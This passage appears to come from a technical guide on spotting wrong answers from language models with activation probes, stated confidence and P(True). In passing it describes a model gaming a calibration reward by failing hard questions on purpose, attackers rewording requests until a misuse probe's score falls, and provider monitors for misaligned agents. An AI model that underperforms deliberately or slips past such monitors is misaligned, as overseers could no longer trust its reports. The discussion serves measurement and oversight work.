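Averaging is a compromise between these. *The cognitive companion* averaged each layer's vectors over the last ten tokens. Storing those averages for all 42 layers would take 215 kilobytes per answer. A deployer who doesn't yet know which layer or token works best can store the vectors for every layer and token from a few thousand graded answers, use them to choose, and then keep only what the probe needs.

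A deployer who keeps only the scores can't use them to train a better probe. But reviewers will usually need the text anyway, and the deployer can recompute any activation later from the text and the model's weights. This will often be cheaper than storing activations.

A file of activations can reveal the text that produced it, even though it looks like meaningless numbers. The vector that enters the first layer comes from a fixed table with one entry per token (sometimes with information about position added), so anyone with the same open model can look up the words. Later layers are harder to reverse, but someone who suspects a particular text can run it through the model and compare the activations. If the prompt contained a customer's name and debts, the deployer should protect the activations as carefully as the prompt and delete them on the same schedule.

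A probe itself adds little delay; the delay comes from copying vectors off the GPU and from any pause while the software waits for the score. A deployer can avoid the pause by scoring answers in the background, but the analyst may then read the wrong growth rate before the alarm arrives. *Undercurrent* notes that a probe can act at every token, while text filters on streamed output check it in chunks. This advantage is small for an error in a final figure, because the deployer can hold back a short answer until the score is ready.

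Hardware is the bigger expense for a deployer who doesn't already run its own model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. At 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, renting sixteen GPUs costs 28,800 dollars in a 30-day month, regardless of use. That works out to 96 cents per answer at 1,000 answers a day, or about one cent at 100,000 a day if the machines could keep up. The deployer also needs staff to keep the capture code working when the serving software changes, an expense that is easy to overlook because the probe itself is just a weighted sum.

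Switching to an open-weight model to get access to activations may also leave a deployer with more errors to catch, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model gets 100 of 1,000 filings questions wrong, and reviewers find 40 of those errors by checking the 150 most doubtful answers according to output-side signals. That leaves 60 errors. If an open model gets 150 questions wrong, reviewers checking the 150 answers its monitor flags would have to find 90 errors to leave only 60, which is 60% of its errors compared with 40% for the closed model.

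Switching from a closed model to an open one just to use a probe makes sense only if the two perform nearly equally well on the deployer's own questions. General benchmarks are a poor guide to this because many business tasks are easier than the problems on which the best models differ. A deployer who already runs an open model for confidentiality or price has a much stronger reason to try a probe, since most of the work of getting access to activations is already done.

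### Probes that providers run

Companies with closed models read activations for their own purposes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors its internal traffic. The later stages are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The system looks for misaligned models and unauthorised behaviour by AI agents so that staff can step in before an incident escalates.

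One likely reason for putting probes first is that they take less compute than text-based classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that a probe reuses features the model has already computed, while a text-based classifier needs another language model to process the whole output. With the same compute, a provider can therefore score far more traffic with probes than with a second model.

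Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a further reason for white-box monitoring, which means inspecting activations directly. Lindsey worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes white-box monitoring more urgent. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from trying to understand networks completely towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including work on misalignment that a model does not put into words.

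Part of this argument also applies to ordinary errors. If a model writes "42/462" before it gives 9.1%, a reviewer can spot the wrong denominator, but if it does the division without writing it out, the reviewer sees only a plausible figure. The text is then less help in finding the mistake, though this does not mean a probe would find it.

Outside companies can build similar monitors when the weights are open. Goodfire did this for agents that cheat on their tasks in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). But none of these monitors is designed to detect ordinary factual errors. A probe for misuse estimates whether someone is trying to do harm, and a probe for misalignment estimates whether the model is behaving in a way its developers would not allow. If an analyst asks an honest question and the model gives an honest but wrong answer, neither probe should flag it. A deployer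 therefore can't assume that an answer has been checked for factual errors just because it passed through the provider's monitoring.

Adapting such a probe to factual errors would take different training data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) gets its labels from a language model that judges stretches of the interaction. That can work for cyber misuse, because the text often shows what the user wants. To label 9.1% as wrong, the judge would need the company's filing and have to do the calculation correctly. A provider with customers in hundreds of fields has few labels for factual errors, but each deployer may have some for its own field.

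The same paper's probe implements one fixed policy for one model, and it is not known whether it transfers to other deployed systems. Its developers hope to build probes that users can direct by describing in writing the behaviour to detect, without new training for each policy. If providers offered such probes, deployers might be able to describe their own targets. It is far from clear that "this figure comes from the wrong year" would work as well as a description of a cyberattack, because when a model confuses two years, its activations may contain no sign of the confusion.

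### Legal rights and requests to a provider

The EU AI Act does not give deployers a right to a model's internals. Its main duties for deployers, in Article 26, concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. A tool that answers an analyst's questions about company revenue would not normally count. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover accuracy and, where applicable, to help deployers interpret the output. A provider can do all of this without disclosing a single activation. (The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.)

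A company that builds its own filings assistant on someone else's model may also count as the assistant's provider under the Act, which would entitle it to some extra information. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their systems. The required contents include the model's architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats, but not token probabilities, activations or probe scores. Article 92 allows deeper access, including to source code, but gives that power to the Commission for its own evaluations of general-purpose models.

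A deployer who wants more than this has to negotiate with the provider. The smallest request is for token probabilities from the exact model and reasoning setting the deployer uses. The provider already computes these probabilities, and the deployer could also use them to calculate P(True).

A larger request is that the provider train and run a probe for the deployer. The deployer would supply questions, answers and grades. The provider would fit a few thousand weights to its own activations and return one number with each new answer. This avoids releasing the activations, which competitors could use to help train copies of the model. The deployer should keep some graded answers to itself and test the probe on those, because the provider could otherwise report good results on the answers it used for training.

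Providers have a good reason to keep misuse probe scores private, since an attacker who could see them could reword a request until the score fell. This reason is much weaker for error scores, because a customer who wants correct answers gains nothing by fooling the probe. If a provider already has a probe for factual errors, the deployer should ask which errors it was trained on, which model version it was trained for, and what share of errors it catches at a given flag rate. The deployer should also ask for notice before the provider changes the weights behind a model's name, because a probe fitted to the old activations may not work on the new ones.

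## Eliciting stated confidence and measuring what it is worth

A deployer can ask a model for its confidence without access to the model's internals, so stated confidence is the natural signal to try first and the baseline a probe has to beat. Its usefulness depends heavily on how the deployer asks. A poor prompt makes stated confidence look less useful than it could be, which makes any probe compared with it look better.

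### Numbers, word labels and the option to pass

Most deployers who ask a model for its confidence ask for a number from 0 to 100. They can instead have the model choose from a short list of phrases and convert each phrase to a probability, or let the model skip a question and treat that as a sign of doubt.

Ghosh and colleagues tried all three formats on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used six sets of 500 questions: popular and obscure facts from the PopQA benchmark, harder facts from SimpleQA, school arithmetic from GSM8K, and easier and harder competition problems from MATH. They also fixed their hypotheses and pass rules in advance. One hypothesis was that every pair of formats would have a rank correlation of at least 0.60. (A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

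All three correlations were low: 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and passing, and −0.069 between numbers and passing. One reason is that 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, so there was little variation to rank. Passing also has only two possible values, which limits how high a correlation can go.

Crowding doesn't explain everything. The pass format gave 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above two-thirds. A model that was really 90% sure should therefore always answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

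These models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent. But the result means that the findings of a study using only one prompt depend on that prompt as well as on the model.

### P(True) and the apparent author of the answer

P(True) avoids this crowding. It is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true, and the deployer can divide it by the combined probability of "true" and "false" to exclude other tokens. If "true" has a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.20, P(True) is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The written verdict would be "true" whether this figure was 0.51 or 0.99, so the probability contains information that the verdict does not.

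*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared P(True) with percentages and a seven-step verbal scale. Six open chat models rated all four options of multiple-choice exam questions. P(True) had the lowest expected calibration error for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the error was 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with percentages and 0.45 with the verbal scale.

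The researchers also varied who appeared to have written the answer by placing the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with the verbal scale. A model's activations also differ between the two cases, because the markers showing whose turn it is are part of the text. To avoid this increase in confidence, a deployer can open a new conversation and present the answer as a user's suggestion.

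Doing so reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the format. Whether it helps find errors is less clear. Three of the four options in every question were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence for every option would have improved calibration, even if it separated right from wrong no better than before. The reduction also varied by model, and was only about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages or the verbal scale.

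### Before or after the answer, and with how much reasoning

A confidence rating given before the answer lets the deployer send a hard question elsewhere without first generating an answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared ratings given before and after answering, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. The later rating had the higher AUROC in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject. For the open models the gain was only 0.02 to 0.08. The largest gain was for Claude on maths, where AUROC rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.79.

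Kale reports that a confidence rating costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much when requested after the answer as when requested before it, mainly because the model has to generate the answer first. A deployer who needs the answer anyway pays extra only for the rating request, and so has little reason to ask beforehand unless the rating will decide whether the model answers.

Reasoning before the answer can make a larger difference. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. The researchers controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off, or by adding "Wait" when it was about to stop too early. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 without reasoning, 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 with the longest reasoning.

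Accuracy rose too, from 41% to 63%, so the ratings with and without reasoning applied to different sets of errors. The comparison is cleaner on the factual questions, where about 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy (51% to 53%) but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

Podolak and Verma used about the same number of tokens to generate ten short answers per question and measured how much the answers disagreed. This gave a slightly higher AUROC on the factual questions, 0.89, but on maths the most common short answer was right only 25% of the time, compared with 56% after reasoning. Reasoning looks like the better use of the tokens when accuracy matters as well as error detection.

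They conclude that the model has no hidden store of confidence to draw on, and that reliable ratings come only from exploring alternatives in writing. That goes further than their evidence, since they didn't read the model's activations. A model that gives unreliable ratings without reasoning may still contain useful information that it failed to report. The Gemma experiments described earlier found a stored assessment in a model that had not reasoned in writing.

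In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) also found an advantage for reasoning models. They gave models a person's sex and minimum age, asked them to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They compared the answers with the true probabilities from US life tables. Five reasoning models from 2025 stated an average confidence of 53.5% and were right 54.2% of the time, while six chat models stated 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence better to the difficulty of the question. Across all the models, average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%.

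### Splitting the Brier score

A change of prompt can improve calibration, resolution or both. To tell which, the deployer can use the split of the Brier score introduced earlier, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. The deployer groups N answers into bins by stated probability. If bin k has nₖ answers, an average stated probability of fₖ and a share oₖ of right answers, and ō is the share of right answers overall, then:

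Brier score = Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²/N − Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²/N + ō(1 − ō)

The terms are, in order, miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. Forecasters call miscalibration "reliability", although a lower value is better. The equation is exact if all the answers in each bin have the same stated probability, and otherwise leaves a small remainder.

For the 842 questions on which Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals, the split is:

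| Signal | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence (word labels) | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Because 28% of the answers were right, uncertainty was 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.202. Always stating 28% would have given that score. Stated confidence improved on it by 0.031, the probe by 0.050 and sampling agreement by 0.056. Almost all the differences between the signals come from resolution.

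The full test sets covered more questions, but the questions were not the same for each signal. On these sets, the expected calibration error was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sampling agreement. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, whereas Ghosh and colleagues had predicted a clear ranking.

Even a resolution of 0.032 may overstate how informative stated confidence is, because the researchers recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and task. If a model always said "fairly confident", recalibration would turn this into a high probability on an easy task and a low one on a hard task, and the pooled figures would show some resolution. A deployer with only one kind of question would not get that benefit. The other rows have caveats too. The probe was trained to predict disagreement among samples, not wrong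 answers, and sampling agreement takes about ten times as much compute as a single answer.

### Improving the reports

Defenders of stated confidence can reply that these experiments used it with little or no adjustment, and that deployers can improve it. The easiest way is to recalibrate it on graded answers. A common method, isotonic regression, replaces each stated value with the share of correct answers observed around that value. It can map neighbouring values to the same probability, but it never maps a higher value to a lower probability.

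Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested the effect of recalibration. They asked three open models to estimate, before attempting a question, how likely they were to answer it correctly, and compared each estimate with the share of 100 attempts that succeeded. Their version of the Brier score uses this share in place of a single right or wrong outcome. Qwen3-8B had been confident about SimpleQA questions it almost always got wrong, and recalibrating it with a simple mapping cut its score from 0.467 to 0.027.

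After recalibration, stated confidence did better than P(True) on six of seven datasets for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while P(True) did better on six of seven for Qwen3-8B. A probe beat both recalibrated formats on every dataset for Olmo 3 7B, but for gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated stated confidence beat the probe on six datasets and tied on the other. Although these scores concern a model's chances of answering a question correctly, rather than whether a particular answer is correct, they show that a probe's advantage over one model's reports may not hold for another model.

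Training can go further, because it can change the order of the scores as well as their level. Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

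reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

The reward needs the point for correctness because, with the penalty alone, an honest report on an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They showed that it can also happen when a reward includes correctness but weights the penalty too heavily. If the penalty is tripled, the average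 reward for an honest report is p − 3p(1 − p), which is negative for any question the model has less than a two-thirds chance of answering correctly. The model could then learn to fail hard questions on purpose, and its calibration would look excellent. A deployer who trains a model this way should check its accuracy as well.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining several paragraphs, with some of the evidence removed. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, their method reduced expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.69, with about the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six benchmarks outside the training data, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.50 for ordinary reinforcement learning,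 but calibration error rose to 0.21.

A linear probe on the ordinarily trained model had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA. It read only the final layer, and Kale found that probes usually worked best in the middle layers, so a better probe might have narrowed the gap. The average token probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, higher than the trained reports, despite a calibration error of 0.36. Its AUROC fell to 0.60 outside the training data. A deployer whose questions rarely change might therefore get as much from recalibrating token probabilities as from retraining the model.

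Another training method, *ConfTuner* (2025), fine-tunes a model to minimize a form of the Brier score that is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. All these methods require access to training, so a deployer using a closed model usually has to rely on the provider's training.

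### Stated confidence in frontier models

Most comparisons between probes and stated confidence use open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For closed models, researchers can at least measure stated confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, word lookup in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% would earn 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point: its score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort.

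A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, but Murphy's split suggests that the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7% confidence. Its actual reports improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%, so the volunteer's reports were an improvement of 0.103. Much of Gemini's good score therefore comes from answering more questions correctly.

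The same models look far worse calibrated on harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale Labs uses the models' stated confidence in their answers to calculate a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps extra weight. In figures from February 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, this error was 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 34%, 32% and 46% of the questions correctly, respectively. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from faulty answer keys. The article cites an investigation suggesting that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

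Question difficulty probably explains much of the contrast. Michael and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder. A provider's published calibration figure is therefore a poor guide to a deployer's task, which may be easier or harder than the benchmark.

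*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) is closer to the filings example. Sánchez had models from six companies search a folder of synthetic finance and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 83% of them were right. The table shows the results for when the folder also held irrelevant documents. It leaves out four answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 that had no usable confidence figure.

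| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 60 | 6 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 80–89 | 26 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| 90–100 | 81 | 72 | 118 | 96 |

If reviewers checked every answer with stated confidence below 90, they would read 37 of Fable 5's answers and find 14 of its 23 errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they would read five answers and find four of its 26 errors. With these four bins, resolution is 0.032 for Fable 5 and 0.016 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Finer differences in confidence, such as between 95 and 99, might separate some of the remaining answers.

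These figures are rough because there were so few questions, and Sánchez's automatic grader sometimes rejected right answers in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the answers it marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about half under a provisional regrading, so some of the apparent confident errors were correct answers.

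Kale's tests give a rough idea of how well closed models rank their own answers by confidence. The confidence GPT-5.4 stated after answering had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.75, depending on the subject, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 0.70 to 0.79. Stated confidence from such models is clearly useful, but another signal could still help.

### Testing formats on in-house answers

The best format varies with the model and the task, so a deployer has to test several on its own questions. Suppose the filings deployer has 1,000 graded answers, of which 200 are wrong. It should have the model rate these same answers in every format. Reasonable formats to test are a percentage, a word label and, where token probabilities are available, P(True), each requested in a separate call after the answer. The deployer can then repeat the most promising format with the answer presented as a user's suggestion, and with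 reasoning allowed before the rating.

The first statistic to compute is how often each confidence rating occurs. If nine ratings in ten are 95, they can do little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and a scale with more distinct values or a request for reasons to doubt the answer may spread them out. A person should also read some of the answers that the model rated highly but the grader marked wrong, since grading mistakes tend to be concentrated among them.

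The deployer can use 500 of the answers to choose a format and fit the recalibration, then measure the result once on the other 500. Choosing and measuring on the same answers would favour formats that scored well by chance. With 100 errors among the 500 test answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.06, so small differences between formats could be due to chance.

For the chosen format, the deployer should report expected calibration error, resolution, AUROC and the share of errors caught at the flag rate its reviewers can handle. Measuring resolution requires a reasonably large sample, because error rates in small bins differ by chance. With ten equally filled bins and an overall error rate of 20%, a score unrelated to correctness would have a measured resolution of about 0.003 on 500 answers but 0.014 on 100. The deployer should also calculate these figures within each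 type of question. If resolution disappears within types, the ratings only separate easy types from hard ones, which the deployer could do without the ratings.

The recalibration applies to one model and one exact prompt, so the deployer should save both with the results. The deployer should also keep the test answers and their ratings, because any probe it trains later has to be compared on the same answers.

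## Training a probe to predict errors

The filings deployer has 1,000 graded answers, 200 of them wrong, and knows how well the model's stated confidence ranks them. It can use the same answers to train a probe. Collecting and grading the answers is most of the work, because fitting the probe takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

### The procedure

1. Collect answers that the deployed model gave to realistic questions, with the same prompt and settings as in live use.
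2. Label each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Run the questions and answers through the model and save the activations at a few layers and tokens.
4. Set aside half of the answers for a final test.
5. In the other half, standardise the activations, so that each number in the vector has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
6. Fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts the label from the standardised activations.
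7. Repeat this for each layer and token, and keep the combination that best ranks answers left out of the fitting.
8. Calibrate the scores on answers left out of the fitting, then measure the result once on the test half.

The probe computes its score as

p = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d)

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, and d is the length of the activation vector. Each zⱼ is a standardised activation, (hⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ, where hⱼ is the jth number in the vector, and mⱼ and sⱼ are its mean and standard deviation over the training answers. The weight wⱼ sets how much zⱼ counts towards the score, and the constant b shifts every score. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.

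Fitting means finding the values of b and the weights that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where yᵢ is the label of answer i and pᵢ is its score. The first part is large when the probe gives wrong answers a low probability of error or right answers a high one. The second part is the regularisation, which penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

The regression needs the penalty because it has 4,096 weights to fit and only 500 answers to fit them to. Without it, the regression could almost always find weights that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, even if someone had assigned the labels at random, and the resulting probe would be useless on new answers.

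Standardising makes the penalty apply evenly across dimensions. Without it, a dimension whose values vary by hundreds needs only a tiny weight to affect the score, so it incurs little penalty. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that standardising made almost no difference, but its classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A tree depends only on the order of the values in each dimension, so this result doesn't carry over to logistic regression.

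### An example with two-dimensional activations

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, and the deployer has eight graded answers, four right and four wrong. Across these answers, the first number has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Activation | Standardised | Right answers | Wrong answers | Probe's score |
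| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 10) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (2, 50) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (6, 10) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (6, 50) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

Either number alone ranks these answers with an AUROC of 0.75, and their sum reaches 0.875. Since the two numbers are equally informative, the regression gives them equal weights, and b is 0. Without a penalty, the weights would grow indefinitely, because larger weights always push the scores in the top and bottom rows closer to 0 and 1. Four answers are too little evidence for such extreme scores. With λ at about 0.24, both weights are 1.

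If a new answer has the activation (5, 45), its standardised values are 0.5 and 0.75. They add up to 1.25, and σ(1.25) is 0.78, so the probe estimates a 78% chance that the answer is wrong.

An even simpler method than regression is to subtract the average activation of the right answers from that of the wrong answers and use the result as the weights. Here the averages are (−0.5, −0.5) for the right answers and (0.5, 0.5) for the wrong ones, so the difference is (1, 1), which has the same direction as the regression weights. With real activations the two methods usually give different directions, because the regression also accounts for how the activation values vary together.

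### Reading activations before the answer

The choice of token determines what information the vector can contain.

| Token read | What the vector can reflect | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token of the prompt | The question and source text | Same score for every answer to that prompt |
| Last token of the answer | The question, source text and answer | Late layers mostly prepare the next token |
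| Token after the answer | The same, and that the answer is complete | May need one extra step of computation |
| Average over the answer | Every stage of the answer | One bad token can disappear in a long text |

A probe on the last prompt token predicts, before the model writes anything, whether its answer will be wrong. If the analyst asks the growth question twice and gets 10% and then 9.1%, the probe gives both answers the same score. It can find questions that the model tends to get wrong, but it can't tell which attempts at the same question are wrong.

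In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probe on general trivia from TriviaQA, using the difference between averages, and applied it unchanged to five other question sets. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that received only the question's text, converted to a vector by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

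| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text-only classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple sums | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe clearly beat stated confidence on knowledge questions. Part of its lead may come from how the researchers measured stated confidence, since they used a single prompt and had the model rate its chances of being right before it answered. Stated confidence did better on simple sums. The probe was at chance on GSM8K, and probes on the other five models did little better, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60.

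Activations may still contain information about success at maths. Probes trained on any one set of questions did reasonably well on that set, but the directions they found were mostly perpendicular. A deployer whose model does calculations therefore needs to train the probe on graded calculations. The text-only classifier also beat the probe on trivia for the five smaller models, which suggests that a probe's success on familiar questions may come largely from recognising hard ones.

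Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, found a stronger signal in programming. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and passed the tests on 40% of them. A regularised logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Since longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, Di Cicco also tried predicting success from prompt length alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.657. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that a linear fit on prompt length could explain.

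The result rules out prompt length as the main explanation, but not difficulty in general. Di Cicco also stopped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, which likely caused tasks that need long programs to fail, so the probe may partly be predicting solution length. The reported margin of ±0.008 reflects variation across 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. On a new set of 444 tasks, chance alone would move the AUROC by up to about 0.035 either way.

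### Reading activations after the answer

Kale compared confidence ratings from before and after the answer and, in the five open models, also compared probes at those two points. Each probe used the activations at the end of the request for a rating.

| Subject | Probe before the answer | Distilled probe before the answer | Probe after the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
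| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Reading probes after the answer instead of before it raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09. These later readings also had a higher AUROC than the confidence the same models stated after answering, by 0.10 on facts, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on maths. Recalibrating the stated confidence would not close these gaps.

Kale's distilled probe is an attempt to get some of the later information early. It reads the activations before the answer, but it is trained to predict the score that the later probe gives once the answer exists, rather than a label of right or wrong. Training minimises the sum of (c − t)², where c is the distilled probe's score and t is the later probe's. This recovered between half and three-quarters of the difference in AUROC, perhaps because a score of 0.6 is more informative than the label "right".

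Kale reports that distilled probes trained on 25 examples were better calibrated than ordinary early probes trained on 25 labels. However, the later probe that supplied the distilled probes' targets had been trained on about 1,000 graded answers. Distillation can save computing time in live use, but these results don't show that it reduces the number of graded answers needed.

As with confidence ratings, the early version is worth using mainly when the score will decide whether the model answers at all.

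It is less clear which token to read after the answer. In the Gemma experiments, the stored assessment was at the line break following the answer, and changing the token after that had no effect, so being off by one position can matter. In live use, the model often doesn't process the marker that ends its turn, because the software stops as soon as the model produces it. To get the activation there, a deployer has to run one more step or replay the finished text. Since none of these studies compares all the positions on the same answers, it seems best to try the last answer token, the token after it and the average.

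### Choosing a layer

Probes on the earliest layers generally do worst. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that AUROC levelled off around the middle of the network, and that the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, similarly found that performance in six models was flat over the first 40% of layers, rose until about 65%, and was then flat again.

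The best layer to probe also depends on which token the probe reads. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) found that late layers worked best after very short answers, while middle layers were more often best after full sentences. They suggest that the last layers mostly predict the next token, which in a long answer may depend more on grammar than on whether the answer is right.

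The exact choice among the later layers matters little. Di Cicco tested the last eight of 36 layers and found cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878. For a model with 32 layers, trying layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 would probably be enough.

As with prompt formats, the deployer must not use the test answers to choose the layer. The risk of overfitting to them is greater here because 32 layers and three tokens give 96 probes to choose from. The deployer can avoid this with cross-validation. It splits its 500 development answers into five groups of 100, trains on four groups, scores the fifth, and repeats until every group has been scored. It picks the layer, token and λ with the best average score, refits the probe on all 500 answers, and only then uses the test half.

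Di Cicco chose the layer and the penalty this way within each of the 50 splits. The most common choice, in 16 splits, was layer 30 with the strongest penalty available. A strong penalty is to be expected with 2,560 numbers per vector and only about 355 training tasks.

### How many labels a probe needs

A few hundred graded answers are enough to train a useful probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results on trivia with 160 answers, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on all 48,540. In Kale's experiments, calibration improved little after 300 to 400 examples. Subramani and colleagues needed only 25 examples of software tool calls to beat a baseline trained on 1,000, although that baseline only recalibrated the model's output probability.

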